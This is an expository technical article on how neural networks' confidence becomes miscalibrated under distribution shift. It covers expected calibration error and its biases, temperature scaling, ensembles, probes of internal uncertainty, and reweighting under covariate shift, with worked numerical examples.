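# Miscalibration under distribution shift and how neural networks represent uncertainty

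## Calibration, distribution shift and what it means to represent uncertainty

A neural network that classifies images or answers questions usually produces a probability with each answer, called the network's confidence. The network learns from a fixed set of examples, but people may use it on inputs that differ from those examples, a difference known as distribution shift. Under shift, networks tend to make more mistakes. Their confidence often falls much less than their accuracy, so they are overconfident on the inputs where a user most needs a warning.

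In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to sort photographs into 25 broad categories such as dog and fungus. The training photographs covered 383 varieties within those categories. On new photographs of the same varieties, the classifier's accuracy was 91.0% and its average confidence was 93.4%. On photographs of other varieties from the same 25 categories, its accuracy was 60.7% and its average confidence was 82.3%. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, while average confidence fell by only about 11.

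These four percentages can't establish whether the network can represent its own uncertainty, because they describe only its output. The miscalibration could have started in the training data, in the layers before the output, or in the last step.

### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

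$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\cdots+e^{z_K}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$, and its confidence is that value. If the logits for dog, cat and fox are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The answer is "dog", with confidence 0.84.

The formula doesn't guarantee that such answers are right 84% of the time. That depends on training, which adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small. For one example, this loss is $-\log$ of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With unlimited data, minimising the loss would favour the true probabilities. With limited data, once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the logits larger, which pushes a probability of 0.95 towards 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*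 (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) identified this as a likely source of overconfidence. In one of the paper's runs, on a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which the loss on those images rose, so the network was choosing classes more accurately even as its probabilities got worse.

Language models use the same softmax, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of classes. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option labels give a confidence directly. For longer answers, researchers must choose how to combine the token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses the average probability of the tokens in the answer. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, but this verbal confidence may not match the token probabilities.

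### Calibration and expected calibration error

A network is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

The probability on the left is over inputs and labels drawn from a particular distribution. Calibration is therefore a property of a network and a distribution together, and a network with fixed weights can be calibrated on one distribution and badly miscalibrated on another.

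The usual measure of the failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers, distributed as follows.

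| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.715 | | **0.125** |

The ECE is 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points, while overall confidence exceeds overall accuracy by only 11.5 points. They differ because the lowest group is slightly underconfident, and ECE counts gaps in either direction as error. In the opening example, ECE rose from 2.5 points on familiar varieties to 21.7 on unfamiliar ones. Almost all of the error on unfamiliar varieties was overconfidence, since average confidence exceeded accuracy by 21.6 points.

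A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence gives no hint of which answers are wrong. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, as *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

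### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for miscalibration is to divide every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+\cdots+e^{z_K/T}}$$

With $T=2$, the dog, cat and fox probabilities above become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. As $T$ grows, all classes approach the same probability, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, the top class approaches probability 1. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property.

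One chooses $T$ to minimise the cross-entropy on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro show that a unique best value exists as long as the network gets at least one of these examples wrong. If it gets them all right, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and the network's confidence towards 100%. This is a real risk with small samples.

Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on the 100-class photographs from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single number, the temperature $T$. This suggests that the logits already ordered the answers sensibly but had the wrong scale. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the fitting and test examples came from the same distribution. When Ovadia and colleagues corrupted the test images, the ECE of temperature-scaled networks rose steeply with the severity of the corruption. There is no reason to expect a temperature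 fitted to familiar inputs to suit unfamiliar ones, and when the two are mixed together, no single $T$ may suit both.

### Kinds of shift

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines two standard kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the correct label probabilities given an input, $P(Y\mid X)$, stay the same. In label shift, the class frequencies, $P(Y)$, change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same.

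Under covariate shift, a network that had learned the exact label probabilities for every input would remain calibrated whichever inputs became common. If a network loses calibration there, its probabilities must have been wrong for some inputs, perhaps ones that were rare or absent in training. Under label shift, the correct probabilities change, so even probabilities that were exact in training become wrong. Suppose half the scans in a training set show a disease, and a certain finding is four times as common in diseased scans as in healthy ones. The correct probability of disease given the finding is then 0.80. In a clinic where only a tenth of patients have the disease, the odds given the finding are 4 to 9, so the correct probability is 0.31. The network can't detect this change from the scan itself, which is the same in both places.

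Experiments use messier shifts. The most common is image corruption, in which researchers add blur, noise or similar damage at increasing strengths and keep the original labels. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Other experiments test new subtypes of known classes, as in the opening example, which change what the images show but not their quality. For language models, the typical shift is a change of topic or type of question, such as from general trivia to medicine. Some inputs have no correct label among the network's classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Researchers can't compute accuracy or ECE on these inputs, so they can only check whether confidence is low. The general term out-of-distribution (OOD) covers any input drawn from a different distribution than the training data, whether or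 not it has a correct label.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 can mean two different things. Suppose one learner has watched a coin land 10,000 times, half of them heads. Another learner has a different coin and knows only that both sides are the same, and equally likely to be heads or tails. Both learners give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. The first learner's uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome, and more tosses will not reduce it. The second learner's is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge, and one toss will remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

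A common way to put numbers on it uses entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and averages over the models $\theta$ that the learner still considers possible:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[p(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information between outcome and model, measures how much the possible models disagree. Both coin learners have one bit of total uncertainty, which is all aleatoric for the first and all epistemic for the second. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the total alone cannot separate the two kinds. A single softmax output gives only the total.

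The distinction is less solid than the formula suggests. Someone who knew the exact physical state of a fair coin in the air could predict how it lands, so whether even a coin toss counts as random depends on what one takes as given. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other on a case just like the second learner's. Epistemic uncertainty in that case is as large as it can be if measured by disagreement between models, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two quantities had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimators were mostly measuring the same thing. The distinction still helps in asking whether more or different data would have lowered a network's uncertainty, but it is a poor basis for precise claims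 about how much of each kind a network has.

### Four meanings of "represent"

The claim that a network does or does not represent its uncertainty can mean at least four things:

- Someone can decode the information from the features, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from those numbers.
- The output probabilities reflect it: confidence is lower where errors are more likely.
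- The network's behaviour depends on it, for instance when a language model declines to answer.
- The network reports it, in words or as a stated percentage.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined output confidence, verbal confidence, internal activations and behaviour in one set of experiments. They gave language models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and later repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variance in output confidence and 39% of the variance in verbal confidence. To test whether these activations affect behaviour, they calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or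 subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. Verbal and output confidence correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4 across the models, yet each helped to predict when a model would abstain.

All of these results concern the model's confidence, which is only loosely related to whether it is right. A probe on the same activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.59, no better than the output confidence (0.62). Evidently, a confidence signal can be present in a network and influence both its behavior and its stated confidence while only weakly predicting its errors. Research on miscalibration therefore needs to look for information about likely error, not just use a probe to recover the network's own confidence.

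The four meanings can also differ because decoding shows that information is present, but not whether anything later in the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions on a network for language inference, and the interventions found only a few locations where the information affected the result. Some philosophers therefore require more than decodability before they call an activation pattern a representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the pattern carry the information, that the network use it, and that the pattern can be mistaken. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires the first two but not the third.

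Verbal confidence reports are even weaker evidence than output probabilities of how a network represents uncertainty. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that, in four models, ratings on a verbal scale separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, against 0.62 to 0.80 for output probabilities. The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct. A poor verbal report is therefore weak evidence that the output probabilities lack information about correctness, and even weaker evidence that the features lack it.

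### Four candidate explanations

When a network's accuracy falls but its confidence stays high, either information that its predictions are unreliable never entered the network, or that information didn't reach the output. There are four main possible explanations.

The training data may not indicate how unfamiliar varieties differ from familiar ones, in which case any learner, however capable, has to rely on assumptions. Researchers can check this by working out what an ideal learner would have concluded from the same data. If the ideal learner would also be overconfident, the network's design is not the cause.

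A network's features may lose the information that an input is unfamiliar. In feature collapse, the hidden layers map an unfamiliar input to nearly the same activations as a familiar one, and no later layer can recover the difference. A probe on the collapsed features would fail even though the difference is still present in the input or an earlier layer.

The features may contain information about likely errors that is lost in the readout, the step that turns features into a confidence. A probe on the features then predicts errors, while the network's own confidence does not. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes this pattern in small language models, where verbal confidence was near chance while probes on hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

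Finally, the architecture or the loss may prevent the network from representing the information. A network that shrinks every image to a handful of pixels cannot represent fine detail, whatever its training set. Only this one of the four is properly called a representational limit. If it is the cause, the failure should persist even after the missing information is added to the training data.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Information can disappear in the features or in the readout, and uninformative data or an unsuitable architecture or loss function might be the cause. Feature collapse, for example, can result from the training data. Training a network only on the label "dog" does not reward it for distinguishing breeds, so its features may merge them. Su and colleagues attribute their classifier's failure to detect new varieties to this kind of merging, and starting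 from a network already trained on finer categories partly restored the signal. If a probe finds nothing in the features, the information is missing there, but testing whether the network could have kept it requires changing the training data while holding the architecture fixed.

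## Measuring what goes wrong with confidence under shift

ECE can rise under shift even when a network's output still contains information about its errors. Its confidence may be too high overall but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, in which case only the scale is off. Distinguishing this failure from a loss of information takes more than one measure, and ECE, the most popular, has to be interpreted with care.

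### Biases in ECE

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes two opposite biases in ECE. Averaging within groups makes ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. Small groups make it too high, because their measured accuracy differs from their true accuracy by chance, and ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance errors in either direction add to the total.

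Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. Chance alone would produce an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.14 in groups of 8 answers and about 0.02 in groups of 400. If the confidence were 0.95 instead, the gaps would be about half as large. Shift usually moves accuracy from high values towards the middle, so an ECE computed from small groups can rise under shift even if calibration hasn't changed.

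The choice of groups can even reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues compared a family of ResNets on about 40,000 test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The trend between error rate and ECE reversed when they used 5,000 groups of 8 photographs instead of 15 groups. One cannot correct for chance by subtracting a fixed amount, because the overestimate may differ from model to model, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found.

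A partial remedy is to use equal-mass groups, which all contain the same number of answers. Groups of equal width, such as 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0, put most of a confident network's answers in the top group and leave the others nearly empty. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-mass groups gave a consistently smaller bias on three image datasets. However, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator can reliably recover even the squared version of ECE.

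These biases have little effect on measurements of large failures. If a group's true gap is 0.20 and the group holds hundreds of answers, chance will almost never change the sign of the measured gap, so taking the absolute value adds almost no bias. The biases matter when the quantities being measured are around 0.01 or 0.02, such as the difference between two good networks on familiar data or the small errors that remain after a correction.

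### The signed gap, the Brier score and log loss

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, is positive when the model is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident. The signed gap can be zero while ECE is large, if overconfident and underconfident answers balance out, so both measures are needed.

The Brier score avoids grouping altogether. Applied to confidence, it is the average squared difference between the confidence $c$ and the result $r$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $a(c)$ is the accuracy among answers with confidence $c$, the score splits into two parts:

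$$\mathbb{E}[(c-r)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-a(c))^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[a(c)(1-a(c))]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is zero for a calibrated network. The refinement term is small if the confidences sort the answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Log loss, the cross-entropy loss on test examples, splits in a similar way. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score.

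Ovadia and colleagues note that log loss can put too much weight on very small probabilities, and that the Brier score barely responds to the probabilities of rare events. Both scores also get worse when accuracy falls, even if calibration stays perfect, so a worse score under shift isn't by itself evidence of miscalibration.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, build on a more general version of the split. Calibration error is the part of the loss that one could remove by replacing each output with a better one:

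$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] - \min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)),Y)]$$

Here $f(X)$ is the network's output, $\ell$ is the loss, and $g$ is any function that sees only that output. To estimate the difference, they fit $g$ on part of the test data and measure how much it lowers the loss on the rest. An imperfect $g$ lowers the loss too little, so on average the estimate is a lower bound on the true error. Their contribution is to extend this method to the absolute gaps that ECE uses, and to split the result exactly into overconfidence and underconfidence. No adjustment to the output can reduce the loss that remains after the best $g$; that would require more information about the input.

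### Level and ranking

Suppose two networks, A and B, answer the same 100 shifted inputs. Both give 50 answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.75. Network A gets 40 of its higher-confidence answers right and 20 of the others. Network B gets 30 right in each group.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Signed gap | +0.25 | +0.25 |
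| ECE | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.273 | 0.313 |
| Calibration part | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Refinement part | 0.200 | 0.240 |

These networks have the same ECE and signed gap, but different AUROCs. Network A has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which make 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs, and another 1,000 pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 1,700/2,400, or 0.71. In network B, the confident half is no more accurate than the other half, so the AUROC is 0.50.

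Both networks can reach perfect calibration, with an ECE of zero, through a correction that never places a less confident answer above a more confident one. For network A, 0.95 becomes 0.80 and 0.75 becomes 0.40. For network B, both values become 0.60. If a user then keeps only the more confident half of A's answers, 80% of them are right. B's confidence is now the same for every input, so the user cannot use it to judge which answers are more likely to be right.

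Network A had only an error of level. Its confidences were too high, but their order was still useful. Network B had errors of both level and ranking. Only the ranking error is evidence that the confidence lacks information about likely mistakes, and that information may still be present in the other output probabilities or in the hidden layers.

### Fitting a temperature on the shifted data

Fitting a temperature on labelled examples of the shifted data shows how much of a calibration failure is an error of scale. This is a diagnostic control rather than a practical repair, because most deployments lack those labels and labels from the original data are no substitute. If the fitted temperature removes the ECE, the network's logits only needed rescaling by a single number that the original data didn't supply. Any error that remains needs another explanation.

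*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) includes this control. One of its datasets, Office-Home, contains images of everyday objects in 65 categories and four styles, including clip art and product photographs. The networks had labels for one style and were tested on another. Average ECE was 0.268 without correction, 0.168 with a temperature fitted on the familiar style, and 0.062 with one fitted on the new style. The pattern was similar for networks that classified Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable and were tested on a new kind of product, such as kitchen appliances after books. The three figures were then 0.167, 0.092 and 0.022.

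In *PseudoCal*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) repeated the control with other training methods. For one method on Office-Home, ECE fell from 0.268 to 0.194 with a temperature fitted on images in the familiar style, and to 0.022 with one fitted on images in the new style. On VisDA, a larger dataset in which networks go from simulated images to real ones, the same method's ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.137 with a temperature fitted on simulated images, and to 0.009 with one fitted on real images.

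In these experiments, correcting confidence with a single number removed between three quarters and 95% of the calibration error under shift. The main caveat is that the networks had trained on unlabelled images or reviews from the new domain. A network trained without data from the new domain might make less uniform errors.

The small remainder on Office-Home, 0.022, may be mostly noise, because a perfectly calibrated network with 65% accuracy would get an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03 by chance on 3,000 answers in 15 equal groups. The 0.062 looks too large to be mostly noise. One possible reason for it is that different inputs need different temperatures. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) studied this in a simulation, using labelled examples from the shifted distribution. As the shift grew, inputs close together in the network's feature space increasingly tended to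 share the same remaining error, and corrections based on each input's neighbours in that space brought larger gains in log loss and accuracy.

The remainder can also be small when the confidences are uninformative. Suppose networks A and B were classifying inputs into just two classes. The best temperature would be about 3.0 for A, leaving an ECE of 0.13, and about 6.0 for B, leaving only 0.04. B would look better calibrated even though its confidence is useless. A would keep the larger error because the predicted class out of two always has a probability of at least 0.5, so no temperature can lower the confidence of A's less confident half of predictions to their accuracy of 0.40. The control therefore has to be read together with AUROC. One should compute AUROC both before and after the fit, since with more than two classes a temperature can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence.

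### Corrupted images and ensembles

A 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues made calibration under shift a standard test. Besides plain networks and temperature scaling, they tested ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks. Each ensemble had ten networks with the same architecture and training data, differing only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. They tested image classification on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also tested predicting clicks on online advertisements, with a growing share of the categorical inputs replaced at random.

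The table gives the median ECE over all the shifted versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in brackets.

| Data | Plain network | Temperature fitted on familiar data | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| Advertisements | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

In a 2020 blog post about their work, Snoek and Nado wrote that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". These medians and quartiles show that only for the advertisements. On images, temperature scaling still lowered ECE, though ECE remained high under the strongest corruptions.

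The ensembles are more interesting for understanding how networks represent uncertainty. They used the same data and architecture as the plain networks, but their median ECE on ImageNet was less than a third as large. Extra capacity doesn't seem to be the reason, because a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. One explanation is that the members agree on familiar images and disagree on strange ones, so the average is less confident where it should be. But averaging also lowers confidence in general, which would help any overconfident network. Without a temperature fitted on the corrupted images, we can't distinguish these explanations using the ECE figures. The ensembles were also more accurate than plain networks among high-confidence answers, which is some independent evidence of better ranking.

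Ensembles were still overconfident when a test included unfamiliar classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. The ensemble did better than the other methods, but fewer than 65% of its answers with confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Newer image classifiers

Two years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. ECE still generally rose with the severity of corruption, but it rose more slowly in two recent families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in a ResNet. The advantage remained after temperature scaling on clean ImageNet photographs. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean photographs but better calibrated on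 badly corrupted ones.

Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major cause, partly because the amount of training data seemed to make little difference. They trained one ResNet design on three initial training sets, ranging from 1.3 million to 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a small version was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for the three sets. However, they made this comparison on clean ImageNet photographs, so it is weak evidence about whether more data helps under shift. The newer families were also more accurate, and accuracy correlated with good calibration on shifted data. A fair test of calibration would therefore compare networks under shifts that reduce their accuracy by the same amount.

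By 2025 the usual pattern had partly reversed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older classifiers (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) that had extensive pretraining. On familiar ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). The newer networks' ECE fell as the photographs were corrupted more severely. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

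Some of this improvement comes from where the networks started. Suppose a shift raises the signed gap of two networks by the same 0.07. If one starts at −0.09, it ends at −0.02 and its ECE will probably fall, while if the other starts at +0.04, it ends at +0.11 and its ECE will rise. Hekler and colleagues found that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network, but much less in the newer ones, so the newer networks had both a better starting point and a better response to shift.

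The underconfidence also explains why temperature scaling can worsen calibration under shift. Fitting a temperature on clean photographs removes the underconfidence, which would otherwise offset some of the overconfidence that shift causes. This correction raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth.

The reversal didn't carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT to about 10,000 images of skin lesions, then corrupted the test images. ECE rose along with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the earlier robustness came from training, particularly pretraining on vast amounts of similar data, and not from architecture. This is reasonable, since the same architectures behaved differently after training on different data, but the comparison isn't controlled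 because the number of classes, the size of the dataset and the kind of image changed too. Pretraining also can't fully explain the difference, because the ViT in the older group had been pretrained on a large version of ImageNet as well.

### Satellite images under cloud

More recent pretrained networks can still fail badly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features, on four datasets of satellite and aerial images. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear readout on top of each. Eight encoders had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the others on ordinary photographs. On clear images the two groups were nearly identical, with accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038.

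They then added artificial cloud at five levels of severity. At the third level, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and almost every network was overconfident. The ECE of the satellite-pretrained group was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. For the group pretrained on ordinary photographs, the figures were 0.241 and 0.251.

Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clear images per dataset and no cloudy ones. The result confirms that a temperature fitted on clear images doesn't transfer to cloudy ones, but it doesn't rule out an error of scale. A temperature fitted on labelled cloudy images might have removed most of the 0.40, or very little.

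Another of their measures, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (eAURC), does show a problem with ranking. The risk-coverage curve tracks the error rate as a user accepts a network's answers in order of confidence, starting with the most confident. The eAURC compares this curve with the one for a perfect ordering, so zero is best. It rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth.

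Part of that rise follows from the fall in accuracy alone. At accuracy $a$, a random ordering has an expected eAURC of about $-a\ln a$, which is 0.15 at an accuracy of 0.84 and 0.37 at 0.34. The networks' eAURC was about a quarter of the random value on clear images and about half of it under the third level of cloud. These fractions are rough because they combine averages over many networks and datasets. They suggest that confidence became much less useful for picking out errors under cloud, though it was still better than a random ordering. Correcting only the overall level of confidence would not reverse this loss.

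Lehmann and colleagues also examined whether the encoders' features could explain the overconfidence. Corruption changed the features of the satellite-pretrained encoders less than those of the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between clean and corrupted features was about 0.82 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and 0.61 for the rest. If corruption hardly changes the features, the readout's confidence is unlikely to fall much. However, the evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and one of them, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident.

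Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear readout with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a distribution over possible functions instead of a single one. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The new readout may have been detecting the cloud, or it may have been less confident about everything.

### Evidence against a fixed limit

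Neural networks can avoid overconfidence under shift. Newer ones don't fail in the same way as older ones, and the differences are too large to be explained by anything all neural networks share. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely shifted photographs. In the satellite study, the two groups of encoders had ECEs of 0.400 and 0.241 under the same cloud and with the same kind of readout.

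Underconfidence under shift does not show that a network responds to the shift, because training that lowered all of its confidences could have the same effect. Better evidence would be that average confidence falls along with accuracy, or that AUROC stays high when familiar and shifted inputs are mixed. The small change in the newer networks' signed gap is therefore better evidence than their low ECE, because it means that their confidence fell almost as much as their accuracy.

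The comparisons also do not rule out a limit in a particular architecture or training method. The architecture, data and training procedure all changed together with each generation of models, so Minderer and colleagues could point to architecture and Hekler and colleagues to training, but neither group isolated the cause. Low confidence is the right response only if the training data gave some reason for it, and none of these measurements can establish whether it did.

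## Working out what any learner could have known

Whether overconfidence under shift counts against a network depends on what any learner could have learned from its training data. For covariate shift, we can work out much of this with a short calculation. The source is the training distribution, and the target is the distribution in use. Covariate shift changes only how often each input occurs, so if an answer to input $x$ is right with probability $a(x)$ in the source, it is right with the same probability in the target.

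### The target gap as a reweighted source gap

Let $c(x)$ be the network's confidence on input $x$, and let $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ be the density ratio, which measures how many times more common $x$ is in the target than in the source. Since $p_T(x) = w(x)\,p_S(x)$, an average over the target is an average over the source with weights $w$. Among inputs that receive confidence $c$, the gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore

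$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[c-a(X)\mid c(X)=c]}_{\text{target gap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S[\,w(X)\,(c-a(X))\mid c(X)=c\,]}{\mathbb{E}_S[\,w(X)\mid c(X)=c\,]}$$

The denominator only rescales the weights so that they average to one. The formula requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. Otherwise, $w$ would involve a division by zero.

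If every term $c-a(x)$ were zero, no reweighting could produce a gap, so a gap in the target exposes an error that was already present for some group of source inputs. A network can be calibrated in the source despite such errors if they cancel out. In that case the formula simplifies to

$$\text{target gap} = -\frac{\text{Cov}_S(w,\,a\mid c)}{\mathbb{E}_S[w\mid c]}$$

The network becomes overconfident if inputs it tends to get wrong become more common, and underconfident if inputs it tends to get right become more common. A shift unrelated to difficulty does not affect calibration.

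Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, derived the same reweighting for the loss used to fit a calibration method and illustrated it with artificial two-class data. They recalibrated a small network on source data, so that 70–80% of the source points with predicted probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. In the target, nearly 100% of the points in that band were positive, and recalibrating on the source had made the network's calibration there worse. When they instead weighted each source point by its true density ratio, the result was close to what labelled target data would have given.

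Reweighting can also work when the ratio has to be estimated. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) applied conformal prediction to a model that predicts a robot's movements. This method uses past errors to choose a range of outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability. Ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time without shift, but only 55.0% of the time under the strongest shift. Weighting the source errors by an estimated density ratio recovered 35.9 points. The predictor was the same throughout, so the labelled source data already contained what was needed to correct its uncertainty. The corrected ranges were wider because fewer source examples carried most of the weight.

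### An example with two types of input

Suppose a network is right on 90% of type A inputs and 50% of type B inputs, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.86. Type A makes up 90% of inputs in the source and 20% in the target, and the rest are type B.

| Input type | Source share | Target share | Accuracy | Gap at confidence 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.36 |
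| Overall, source | | | 0.86 | 0 |
| Overall, target | | | 0.58 | +0.28 |

In the source, the two errors cancel (0.9 × 0.04 = 0.1 × 0.36), so the network is perfectly calibrated. In the target, the type B error outweighs the type A error, and the network is overconfident by 28 points. A network that distinguished A from B and gave them confidences of 0.90 and 0.50 would stay calibrated in any mixture of the two.

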